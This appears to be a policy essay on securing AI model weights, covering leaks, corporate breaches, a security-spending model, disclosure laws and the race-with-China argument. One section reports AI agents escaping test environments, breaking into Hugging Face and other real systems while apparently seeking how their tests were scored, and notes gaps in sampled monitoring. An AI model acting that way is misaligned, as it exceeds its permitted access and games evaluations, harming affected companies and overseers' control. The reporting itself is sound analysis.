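Wiz's 65% figure is weaker evidence for comparing smaller developers with hyperscalers. The list contains only private companies, so Google, Microsoft and Amazon were not in the sample. A company counts towards the 65% whether it leaked one minor key or credentials for all its systems. Many firms on the list build products on other companies' models and have no frontier weights to steal. Wiz did not report that anyone had used the leaked keys to steal a frontier model.

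In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet, with no password. It held more than a million lines of records, including users' conversations and secret keys, and a visitor could have taken full control of it. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported the problem. The exposure put users' privacy at risk, and an attacker could have used the keys to get further into DeepSeek's systems. It did not put the weights of DeepSeek's main models at risk, because anyone could already download them.

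Mistral is the only smaller firm in this record that lost the weights of a capable model. In January 2024 a file of unknown origin appeared on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and users noticed that it closely resembled Mistral's best model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. This is the less certain of the two leaks that RAND counts.

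Meta's first LLaMA model is the certain case of a leak. Meta gave it to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to copy. Meta's vast data centres and large security department did not prevent this. The two clearest leaks of weights came from one very large company, Meta, and one small one, Mistral, and happened in almost the same way. Each company had given copies of a model to outsiders, and an outsider passed one on. Two cases are too few to give a rate, but they don't suggest that company size was the deciding factor.

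In March 2026, documents about Anthropic's coming Mythos model leaked. *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns* (Curry, 2026) describes the documents, in which the company called the model its most capable yet and warned of the cyber risks. The model itself did not leak, despite the headline, but a rival could have learned from the documents roughly what Anthropic was about to release.

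### The 2026 break-ins by AI agents

In July 2026, AI models carried out several break-ins. According to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack while the company was testing them. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, concluded that the agents had mainly been seeking information on how their test would be scored.

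Both companies are smaller developers under the definition that goes with Harris's claim, and both had a security failure when OpenAI's agents got out of a test and into Hugging Face's servers. Anyone can download most of the models on Hugging Face, and the public accounts do not mention any stolen frontier weights. OpenAI's failure is more useful as evidence about theft, because its agents reached another company's servers even though OpenAI had reportedly been blocking unapproved internet connections a year earlier.

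Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that on 30 July it reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside firm had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, and Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' usual restrictions on hacking. By thezvi's count, the models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic noticed only when the news from OpenAI prompted it to check its past tests.

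These were also safety failures, but they are relevant to theft because a thief could use an unnoticed way out of a test environment to steal data. The connection is weaker where the test ran in an outside firm's environment, as Anthropic's did, because the weights were probably not stored there. A model can run on servers elsewhere and work in the test environment by exchanging messages with it.

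The cases show fairly clearly how little the companies were watching. Anthropic monitors some kinds of internal traffic in full, but rud.is writes that the incidents occurred in a kind where it checked only 0.2% of exchanges. A spy whose activity passed through the same channel would have had a good chance of going undetected. An evaluator from METR spent three weeks in February and March attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed.

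### Failures at the large firms

The harshest official finding against any company in this record concerns Microsoft, a hyperscaler. In the summer of 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the digital passes that let users into their email. They read the mail of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. In the spring of 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, reported that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and that the company could have prevented the intrusion.

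The board found that Microsoft learned of the break-in from the State Department, which had noticed it first, and that other large cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. So security differs among hyperscalers, and it may vary as widely as it does among smaller labs.

The hackers took emails, not model weights. Although Microsoft may guard its models better than it guarded that key, the key was among the most sensitive things the company had. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* lists Microsoft, the State Department and US telecommunications companies among recent victims of Chinese hackers. It also cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that Chinese hacking activity rose 150% in 2024.

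The best-known insider case is at Google. In 2024 American prosecutors accused one of its engineers, Linwei Ding, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips. Thiergart puts the number of documents at more than five hundred and says that most people consider Google a leader in security. *Google и др. раскритиковали за слабую защиту ИИ*, a Russian news item published by Ferra.ru at the time, adds that he allegedly took them for a Chinese AI start-up. Google had paid for counter-espionage for years before the case, which involved know-how rather than model weights.

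For Gladstone's *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Harris and Harris spent a year on research and visited a leading US technology company's data centre with former special forces soldiers who specialised in cyber-espionage. TIME reports that national security officials and data-centre operators told the pair that attackers had stolen intellectual property from an AI data centre belonging to such a company. The pair also heard of an attack on a similar site that would have shut the whole site down for months if it had succeeded.

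The Harrises named neither company and did not say what the thieves took, so outsiders cannot check either story. Gladstone has described only one theft from a data centre, and the victim was "a top U.S. tech company" with its own AI data centre. That sounds much more like a hyperscaler than a start-up. If the theft did happen, it fits poorly with Edouard Harris's claim the year before that hyperscalers were safer.

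The same report describes an attack that would cost as little as $20,000 and could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. That is more than RAND's opportunistic professional can spend but well within the budget of a crime syndicate. The details are secret, and the estimate is Gladstone's own. Harris told TIME that dozens of sites might be impossible to upgrade to the security they would need.

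Such weaknesses can involve both groups, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from hyperscalers. A thief who breaks into a hyperscaler's building may therefore steal a smaller developer's weights. Anthropic had this in mind when it complained of suppliers whose security varies.

### How to read the record

Counting known incidents would favour companies that disclose little or have not been the subject of a published investigation. Anthropic looks careless in this record partly because it published 186 pages about itself. Microsoft's failures are public because an official board investigated them, and no official body has published a comparable investigation of a start-up.

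Large firms also attract more attackers. If foreign hackers made a hundred attempts a year on a hyperscaler and succeeded in 2% of them, but made five attempts on a start-up and succeeded in 20%, the hyperscaler would average two breaches a year and the start-up one. Since nobody knows how many attempts there were, a longer list of breaches at Google and Microsoft would be compatible with Harris's claim being either true or false.

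Small firms' security record looks better than it should because they are less able to detect breaches. Even Microsoft learned of one intrusion from the State Department, and a start-up with no security team might never find out. Outside scans such as Wiz's partly make up for this, but they find only what a company has left publicly exposed. They can't show whether an engineer is copying files, whether two people really have to approve access to the weights, or whether the firm has any defence against bribery.

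Harris is probably right that security is lower at ordinary start-ups. Some of Carlin's clients had not thought about it, most of the companies in Wiz's study had exposed working keys, and many did not respond to a warning. Companies that have employed large security teams for years should do better on such basics. But nobody has published a comparison using the same scan on Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so Harris's claim that security is "far" lower at start-ups is still an impression.

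The evidence doesn't support the claim that security at OpenAI and Anthropic is "far lower" than at the hyperscalers. Their measures in 2026 are much stronger than those of a firm that leaves keys on GitHub, and there are no comparable hyperscaler ratings to set against theirs. Google and Microsoft have both lost secrets they had strong reasons to protect. Google may well protect its weights somewhat better than Anthropic does. A difference of one security level would matter against criminals, but against a Chinese operation with a large budget it might only affect how long the theft takes.

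## Why size affects security, and what could close the gap

A small AI developer and a hyperscaler need many of the same defences, and much of the cost doesn't depend on the size of the company. Both have to decide who may access the model weights, build software that enforces the decision, respond to alarms at night and test their defences by trying to break in. Suppose that work costs $20 million a year. That is a fifth of the budget of a start-up that spends $100 million, but only 0.02% of the budget of a company that spends $100 billion. A hyperscaler can also use the team that protects its email and cloud business to protect its AI models.

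Other costs grow with the company, since every new data centre needs guards and every new employee needs vetting. Security at the top of RAND's scale might strain the budget of a company of any size. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, guesses that defending against the most capable states would take about a third of an AI company's budget. He used to work on Anthropic's security team, but he says the estimate is not well calibrated.

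### Practice, people and growth

Google has been defending itself against governments since long before it had a frontier model to steal. In late 2009, hackers stole some of its intellectual property in an intrusion known as Operation Aurora. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, told a security conference that the attack, which he linked to the Chinese government, had shown that Google was "doing cybersecurity wrong". The company had strong defenses around its network, but anyone who got past them could go almost anywhere inside. The same hackers had targeted several other well-known companies, which either hadn't noticed or didn't want to disclose it.

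Google responded by adopting zero trust, under which being on the company's network no longer gives anyone access. Instead, the system checks each person's right to use each service, wherever they are working. Google also set up Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in its own and other companies' software, and began to warn users whom foreign governments were targeting. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a "near decade-long push" to establish zero trust, starting from a paper that Google published in 2014. It also announces a successor, still in early use, that checks each action a person or AI agent tries to take on each file, whereas the older approach might give access to a whole application.

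Walker said Google had committed $10 billion to cybersecurity over five years, or $2 billion a year. Anthropic could probably afford that now, since it would be about 4% of its annualized revenue for the second quarter of 2026. But it can't buy ten years of learning which controls staff will accept and which they will work around. Even that experience doesn't guarantee much. Linwei Ding allegedly stole from Google well after the reforms, and checking everyone's access rights doesn't keep out an engineer who has them.

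AI developers have more trouble finding security specialists than finding money. The Cipher Brief lists a shortage of security workers among the obstacles they face. According to Ladish, Anthropic's security team in early 2022 consisted of him and one other person, both working part-time. Two years later it had a few dozen people, planned to double in size, and was led by someone with long experience at Google. Ladish thinks most of the best defenders work at technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The shortage therefore probably does more harm to ordinary start-ups, which have to outbid all four.

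Fast growth causes security problems even when a firm can hire. If a company doubles its staff in a year and nobody leaves, half its employees have been there for less than a year. Some will not know the rules, and their managers may not know all the new people. The company also takes on new suppliers, offices and contractors at the same time, and each needs some form of access. The eleven months in which Anthropic's filters were switched off for its vendors' workers may be an example of controls not keeping up with a company's growth.

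### The advantages of being small

A small firm also has fewer people who could betray it. Suppose each person who can copy the weights has a one in a thousand chance of trying to steal them in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is about 2% with 20 such people and about 63% with 1,000. But the risk depends on how many people have access, so a hyperscaler that limits access to 20 people can face less of it than a start-up that gives access to all its staff.

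Young companies have no old software to replace either. Walker said replacing outdated systems was the most effective thing an organisation could do against cyberattacks, because those systems have thousands of bugs in their millions of lines of code. A company founded in 2023 can start with the design that took Google a decade, but it will still depend on a great deal of outside code. According to Nevo's proposal for a national security sprint, published by the Institute for Progress, the codebases of leading AI labs can run to billions of lines.

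Studies consistently find that hackers also prefer to attack larger firms, which have more to steal and more ways in. In 2022, according to Ladish, a hacking group not far from a bunch of teenagers got into Nvidia, largely by tricking people, and took source code and the login details of 71,000 employees. The same group stole source code from Microsoft. Such a group would have fewer people to trick at a start-up with 30 employees.

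This protection disappears once a small firm has something a government wants. The other advantages help only if the firm uses them, which may be why Thiergart found the security of frontier labs so uneven. A small company that keeps its weights on a few well-guarded machines could be quite hard to steal from.

### What a rented computer comes with

Most small developers rent computers from a large cloud provider, which handles part of their security. The provider guards the building, replaces broken hardware and patches the software that separates customers' work. Amazon says it designed the Nitro System, which runs its rented servers, so that no Amazon employee can access a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim.

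The customer still has to protect its own passwords and code, manage its staff, and decide which of them can copy the weights. A thief who logs in with an engineer's password will usually get the engineer's access. The key leaks that Wiz found on GitHub were mostly failures on the customer's side, which a better data centre would not have prevented. A developer that rents from several providers must also configure each one correctly.

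Renting computing power also increases the number of people who could steal a developer's model weights. Anthropic's policy does not require it to protect against sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". A critic on a public forum pointed out that this seems to include data-centre executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If so, the policy exempts Anthropic from protecting its weights against senior staff at companies that sell competing models.

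An Anthropic employee replied that he had understood the phrase to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves. On that reading, Anthropic must still stop a partner's technician who can touch the machines but lacks that authorisation, and he believed it could. The critic answered that this made things worse for Anthropic, because he thought many people at the providers could probably get the weights out with their superiors' support. If so, the company was breaking its own policy.

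Their disagreement is partly about wording and partly about hardware. Nitro's defenders are right that someone who can physically reach a server can't necessarily read what is on it. But NCC Group's finding was about whether a cloud employee could gain access through the system, while the critic was worried about a skilled team with unlimited time alone with a server rack. Thiergart and colleagues give his worry some support, because they found that Nvidia's chips relied on the host computer for part of their protection. A small developer can encrypt its files and choose its provider carefully, but it can't redesign the chips or vet the provider's technicians.

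### How much a firm should spend

Economists have a simple model for how much all this protection is worth to a company. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm that wants to protect one set of information and has to choose how much money, z, to spend. They call the chance that an attack succeeds without further spending v, for vulnerability. The potential loss, L, is the cost of a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks. In one version of the model, spending z cuts the chance of a successful attack to

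v / (az + 1)

where a measures how much protection each dollar buys. The first million helps most, and no amount of money brings the risk to zero.

The firm wants the lowest total of spending and expected loss, which is z + vL/(az + 1). It should keep spending until another dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

z = (√(vaL) − 1) / a

Suppose, for example, that somebody is certain to attack, that half of attacks succeed without extra protection (v = 0.5), and that a is 0.1 per $1 million. The first $10 million spent on extra protection then halves the risk.

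| Loss from a theft | Best spending | Remaining chance of theft | Spending as a share of expected loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $12 million | 22% | 25% |
| $1 billion | $61 million | 7% | 12% |
| $10 billion | $214 million | 2% | 4% |

The inputs are invented, and nobody has measured v or a for an AI developer, but the pattern would hold with quite different numbers. A firm with less to lose should spend less and accept a higher risk, even if its managers are competent and its attackers are the same. In this example, a firm that would lose less than $20 million should spend nothing extra. The lax security that Harris's insiders described at a small company may therefore have been a sensible business decision.

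The example understates small firms' disadvantage because it assumes the same a for every firm. A company that can't hire specialists gets less protection for its money. The formula also leaves out fixed costs, although Gordon and Loeb note that a large enough fixed cost would stop a firm from investing at all. In the example, the $100 million firm is about $15 million better off with the best level of spending than with none. If it first had to pay $20 million for a security team before any of this spending worked, it would do better to spend nothing and stay at a 50% risk. The $1 billion firm gains about $369 million from its spending, so it would still be about $349 million better off after paying the $20 million.

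Gordon and Loeb show that in this version of the model, and in another, the best amount to spend on security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* recounts how mathematicians later extended this limit to many more cases, though the limit can fail under looser assumptions.

The other version of Gordon and Loeb's model, in which very exposed information is too expensive to be worth protecting, matters for algorithmic insights. With one set of numbers, the firm spends nothing when the vulnerability is above roughly 70% or below roughly 10%. A training method that 300 employees know, and that some of them discuss outside work, might be above the upper threshold. The company would then do better to guard the weights and try to stay ahead on ideas.

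### The part of the loss that others bear

When a company decides how much to spend on security, it counts only its own losses. If a Chinese laboratory copied an American developer's best model, the developer might lose some sales, while the United States might lose months of its lead. The Institute for Progress essay gives a starker example, in which a foreign government hides a back door in a model for use in a war, and the company's peacetime profits don't suffer.

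Suppose two firms hold equally capable models, and the theft of either would cost the country $10 billion. The larger firm would bear $1 billion of this, so it spends $61 million on security, which leaves a 7% chance of theft. The smaller firm would bear $100 million, so it spends $12 million, which leaves a 22% chance. The expected national loss is about $700 million at the larger firm and $2.2 billion at the smaller one. The best amount for the country would be $214 million at each firm. Raising the smaller firm's budget by $201 million would prevent about $2 billion in expected losses.

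Both firms therefore spend too little on security, and the smaller one falls further short. Maryland Smith's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) describes a recent paper in which Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou apply the model to attacks that use AI. They count damage to national security among the losses that fall on outsiders, and recommend that organisations take such losses into account. It is unclear why a company would do so voluntarily when its competitors don't.

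Gordon and Loeb did not design the original model for national assets or catastrophic losses. It assumes that a firm cares only about average losses, and so would be indifferent between a certain loss of $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million. A government that could lose something irreplaceable should be more cautious and spend more than $214 million. The model also covers a single moment and ignores any advantage from moving first. A company in a race might spend less than $61 million, because money and engineers that go to security can't go to its next AI model.

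Ladish thinks commercial incentives might take companies to SL3, and perhaps some to SL4, but not to SL5. The ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic fit this so far.

### Laws that begin at $500 million

American laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to publish what they do. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both distinguish frontier developers from large frontier developers. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a frontier developer in New York has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large one also has annual revenue above $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says New York took the revenue threshold from California, replacing one based on computing power. The New York law takes effect in January 2027.

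Security duties fall on large developers. In California, they must publish a yearly framework that covers their cybersecurity practices, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Smaller frontier developers must publish a report on each model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Those details don't help readers judge whether someone could steal the model's weights. The New York law does not cover companies that only build on other people's models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

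OpenAI and Anthropic are smaller developers in Harris's sense, but both states' laws classify them as large, so the laws cover the two independent companies that matter most to the national lead. The laws exempt most start-ups because their models are too small. The gap is between these two groups, where a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product could train one of the best models in the world and be required to tell the public almost nothing about its security, because it has no revenue.

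The duties are light even for the companies they cover. Developers may redact parts of the framework to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity or national security. They have good reason to, but what remains may tell the public little. According to Morrison Foerster, New York's amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. In the example, adding $3 million to the cost of a theft would lead the $100 million firm to spend about $330,000 more on security, roughly the cost of one good engineer. A theft might not lead to a fine at all, because losing a model does not necessarily break the Act.

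California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't fit the claim about the lead very well either. It covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A theft that only helped China catch up would not obviously count. The law's supporters can reply that it was meant as a beginning. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development.

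Regulators could also base security requirements on a model's capability instead of its developer's revenue. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI exempts a model from its security commitments if anyone can already download a more capable one. This matches the potential harm from theft much better, because a government gains very little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one, whatever the owner's revenue.

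*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) also proposes sorting models by danger. Low-risk models would remain unregulated. Developers of riskier ones would have to test them, disclose the results and keep the weights secret. For the most dangerous models, the government would also audit the data centres, vet the staff and treat the training methods as state secrets. The level of regulation would depend on what a model can do, including how well it plans and makes decisions by itself. But developers learn much of this only after training, when a spy may already have the weights. A rule based on computing power is cruder, but a company knows before training whether the rule will apply.

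Arnold's opponents are right that companies already have strong reasons to protect themselves. They conclude that rules would only slow companies down, but in the example those reasons justify only $61 million of the $214 million that the country needs the larger firm to spend.

According to the Associated Press, President Trump and six technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed in the White House Accord of September 2026 on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The auditor might help companies prove how secure they are. But the Accord is a set of promises that no court can enforce, the companies that signed it already have large security teams, and it puts no pressure on start-ups that did not sign.

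### Help from the government

Shared standards reduce the fixed costs of security. Once RAND has written out 262 controls for SL3, a start-up doesn't have to pay someone to devise its own. The Cipher Brief proposes that federal agencies publish detailed voluntary guidelines for protecting unreleased models, much as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes safety guidelines for biological laboratories. It also proposes a centre where AI companies could share information about attacks, and a single federal agency responsible for helping them.

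A voluntary guideline makes security cheaper but doesn't make companies want to invest in it. The Institute for Progress essay warns of a race to the bottom, in which any company that invests heavily in security falls behind competitors that don't. A binding standard would avoid this by imposing the cost on every company, at least within the United States.

Threat briefings would give companies information they can't buy, since intelligence agencies sometimes know which laboratory a foreign service is targeting, and how. The Cipher Brief suggests classified briefings like those that operators of critical infrastructure already receive, and the Institute for Progress essay calls for faster security clearances so that more people in the industry can attend.

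Small firms would get the least from this. A start-up may have nobody with a security clearance, and a warning is useless if nobody has time to act on it. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to AI companies had no effect, although they weren't secret. Walker, whose company shares a lot of threat information, cautioned that organisations can concentrate too much on sharing and neglect the security of their own software.

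The government could pay for security work that no single company will fund. The Institute for Progress essay recommends that it fund research into secure chips and software, and have the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with methods that commercial testers can't use. It also proposes small pilot data centres, followed by full-sized ones at SL5. The government would own these and run them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories. They would cost tens of billions of dollars. The essay argues that preparing such tools would not in itself slow AI research, since nobody would have to use them until a model became important enough.

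A developer without its own buildings could gain a lot from renting a secure site. One objection to subsidizing such sites is that taxpayers would be paying to protect some of the richest companies in the world. Anthropic and Google can afford far more than the $214 million in the example, and a law could require them to spend that amount. The case for a subsidy is stronger for a small developer that has a dangerous model but could not afford to secure it.

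The government's own security has also failed. Ladish recalls that Chinese hackers stole 22 million records from its personnel office, including forms on which applicants for security clearances had listed their debts and relationships. He still thinks companies can't reach SL5 without government help, mainly because only a state can test their defences the way another state would. But he would not leave the job entirely to the government, because it can't pay what the best engineers earn and he worries about any government having sole control of the most powerful AI.

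### Protecting the big firms, or leaving a door open

Small developers and their supporters say that security rules entrench large companies, and the example shows how this could happen. If a law made the smaller firm spend the full $214 million, the firm would pay more than twice what it would lose from the theft. It would probably close, sell itself to a hyperscaler or never train the model. A rule requiring certified data centres would help the hyperscalers further, since they own most of the buildings that could qualify.

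The opposite complaint is that thieves will target the developers that the rules don't cover. Ladish cites the F-35 fighter as a precedent. Many companies worked on the plane, and China stole many of its designs partly by breaking into the less secure ones and using that access to reach others. He concludes that AI developers would be easier to protect if there were fewer of them, but opponents of regulation fear a drop in the number of developers.

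Suppose five developers hold equally capable models. Four of them each have a 2% chance of having their model stolen in a given year, and the fifth has a 22% chance. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model gets stolen is about 28%. Halving the risk at all four of the safer firms lowers that chance only to 25%, while cutting the fifth firm's risk from 22% to 7% lowers it to 14%. A thief who can tell which firm is least secure will try there first, so the real difference is probably larger.

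The calculation only works because the five models are equally good. If the careless firm is a year behind the others, spending public money on its defences would do little for the national lead. Most start-ups are in this position. Exempting them spares them the burden that critics of regulation describe and does the country little harm, unless a break-in gives the thief a way into a larger firm's systems, as happened with the F-35.

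A revenue threshold works for ordinary start-ups but not for the rare small developer at the frontier. That developer should meet the same standard as Google, and the fairest way to avoid driving it out of business is for the public to pay some of the difference. In the example, the difference is $201 million, which is a lot to give one company but much less than the $2 billion in expected losses it would prevent.

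## The competitive argument, premise by premise

Holding a small frontier developer to Google's standard of security would slow it down as well as cost it money. Many American politicians and executives object mainly to the delay, because they expect China to use it to catch up.

### The argument at its strongest

A careful version of this argument takes safety seriously but holds that a precaution can leave the country that takes it in more danger. Suppose American companies spend six months on precautions that Chinese companies skip, and fall behind as a result. A Chinese company then builds the dangerous model instead. Americans still face the danger despite their precautions, and the United States can't regulate the company that built the model.

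The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, made a similar point about military AI in 2021. The commission wrote in its report that delay would "push all of the risk onto the next generation of Americans" (quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*).

The argument has three premises:

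- The drag premise: safety and security work slows development by enough to matter.
- The lead premise: the rival does not slow down, so the lead shrinks, whereas speed would have kept it.
- The value premise: the lost lead is worth more than the risk that the work would remove.

A company that accepts all three premises may conclude that it should do less safety work, while a legislature may conclude only that it should leave that work voluntary.

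The argument works whenever the months lost to a safety measure matter more than the risk it removes, even if neither the slowdown nor the country's lead is huge. But all three premises have to be true of the same measure. Showing that a six-month pause would greatly reduce the country's lead does not show that background checks would.

### Who has made it

Vice President J.D. Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as power plants and chip factories (Washington Times, 2025). He also said excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (quoted in Boston Global Forum, *Four Pillars Roundup*, 2025). This is an extreme form of the drag premise, because he was warning of the loss of an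 industry rather than a delay of a few months. But he also said he did not mean that all concerns about safety "go out the window" (Hodges, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025).

Less than three weeks earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order making it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance", as quoted in Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The order gave officials 180 days to write an action plan and told them to review policies stemming from President Biden's earlier AI order. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order applied mainly to the government, so it did not itself stop any company from doing safety work.

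The government then asked for advice on the plan, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes several companies' responses. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", said state laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Amazon said open markets and "technological dynamism" served national security best. Anthropic also endorsed American dominance and wanted fewer barriers to deployment, but it asked for more safety work, in the form of federal agencies that could quickly assess any powerful AI system.

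State laws became the main target. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing that year on the AI race, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. In November Trump called for a single federal standard and said China could otherwise "easily catch" the United States, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). Samuel Field, a fellow at a British think tank, argued in DC Journal that Congress should revive the ten-year ban because the American lead was shrinking fast and over-regulation helped China. But a single federal standard differs from a ban on state laws, because it could be stricter than any of the fifty state standards it replaced.

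The companies and their allies had been making this argument for years. A hostile opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft, published before Trump returned to office, says Meta spent more than $85 million on a campaign whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The investor Marc Andreessen has said that officials in Washington who favoured regulation changed their tone when he brought up China.

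### The September 2026 version

The argument came back in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked companies and governments to slow AI development. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins". The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". Two weeks later Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying that people who want brakes are trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

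A lead that large would weaken his case, because a country far ahead risks less by losing a few months. His warning the previous November that China could easily catch up fits the argument much better.

Trump also called the dangers a hoax. If they are, safety work removes no risk and isn't worth doing even without competition from China, so the race adds nothing to the case against it. The competitive argument matters only if the dangers are real, because it is an argument for accepting them to stay ahead. Trump came closer to making that argument in remarks reported in the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), where he allowed that some guardrails were possible and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks. Johnson also wanted "some guardrails", as long as the country kept its edge.

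The lead premise depends on what China does, and the accounts from that month conflict. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping urged safeguards for AI at the White House. In Mint's *AI to dominate Trump-Xi Jinping talks?*, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Neither statement shows whether Chinese companies would slow down if American ones did.

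Amodei has argued both sides of this. He told senators in 2023 that pausing American development would only hand its power to adversaries. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, his 2026 proposal included common safety standards among democracies and negotiations with authoritarian powers such as China. He still seems to think the rival's speed matters, but now hopes to change it by agreement.

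### Security from the same speakers

People who oppose safety rules often want better security. In his Paris speech, Vance promised to protect American AI and chips "from theft and misuse", according to a transcript published by Grabien. He also said some authoritarian regimes had already stolen AI, conceding part of Edouard Harris's argument about the lead. Parts of the Action Plan call for stronger security too. OpenAI's submission asked the government for classified intelligence about threats, and Field wants to keep the best American chips out of China.

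This is consistent, since anyone who values the lead should want to protect it from theft. But threat briefings and chip controls are mostly the government's work and take up little of an AI researcher's day. Developers themselves have to vet staff and isolate networks, and on those measures a politician who wants both speed and security has to say how much of one he would give up for the other.

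### Abiri's reconstruction

Abiri, a law professor, calls the policy of giving up oversight to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He says it depends on three assumptions, all of which must hold. They match the premises above fairly well, in a different order.

| Premise | Abiri's name | What he says it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Drag | Low drag | Oversight costs enough time to matter in the race, so removing it brings a real gain in speed |
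| Lead | Durable lead | A burst of speed creates a lasting gap that rivals can't quickly close |
| Value | Net strategic benefit | Getting to the frontier first adds more security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away |

"Low drag" is a confusing name, since the people Abiri criticises think the drag is high. He also mentions in passing a requirement he calls visibility, meaning that decision-makers can accurately track progress in AI. Without visibility, nobody would know how large the lead was or whether a rule had reduced it.

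His version differs from the premises in ways that matter when testing them. He attributes to his opponents the view that every month of extra speed is worth more than *any* reduction in risk that oversight brings. Some of the rhetoric does sound like that, but a defender needs to claim only that the months lost to a particular measure are worth more than the risk it removes. Evidence against the broader claim may not refute the narrower one.

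The durable lead assumption is also stronger than some defenders need. A plan to win first and regulate later requires a lasting advantage, but someone who thinks a few months' lead at the right moment could be decisive doesn't need the lead to last. Abiri accepts that a year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits, so much of his case against racing depends on the value premise.

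The three premises treat the rival's speed as fixed, but he sees a milder form of the same reasoning in Beijing, which dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI while keeping its security assessments and content controls. If each government cuts its rules because the other has, both go faster and neither gains on the other, but both run more risk. This is the "mutually assured deregulation" of his title.

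### Where the words change meaning

Much of the argument's persuasive power comes from shifting between security, safety and regulation as though a burden from one were a burden from all three. Complaints about the disclosure laws in California and New York, for example, are largely about paperwork, and they don't show that protecting a weight file or testing a model takes long. Repealing a law saves no time on work that a company would have done anyway. The argument's opponents can make the same mistake. Even if Abiri is right that well-designed regulation can speed up an industry, an air-gapped network may still slow down research.

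A similar mistake is to treat a company's lead as the nation's. Abiri recounts that Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate appearance described American technology companies as a key asset for the country and included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese ones. That may have been true, but Facebook would have been the immediate loser. As in the example of companies A and B, a pause by one company can set that company back more than the nation. A rule that binds every American developer may leave their relative positions unchanged, so that none has much reason to fear its domestic competitors, but it reduces the national lead by the full length of the delay.

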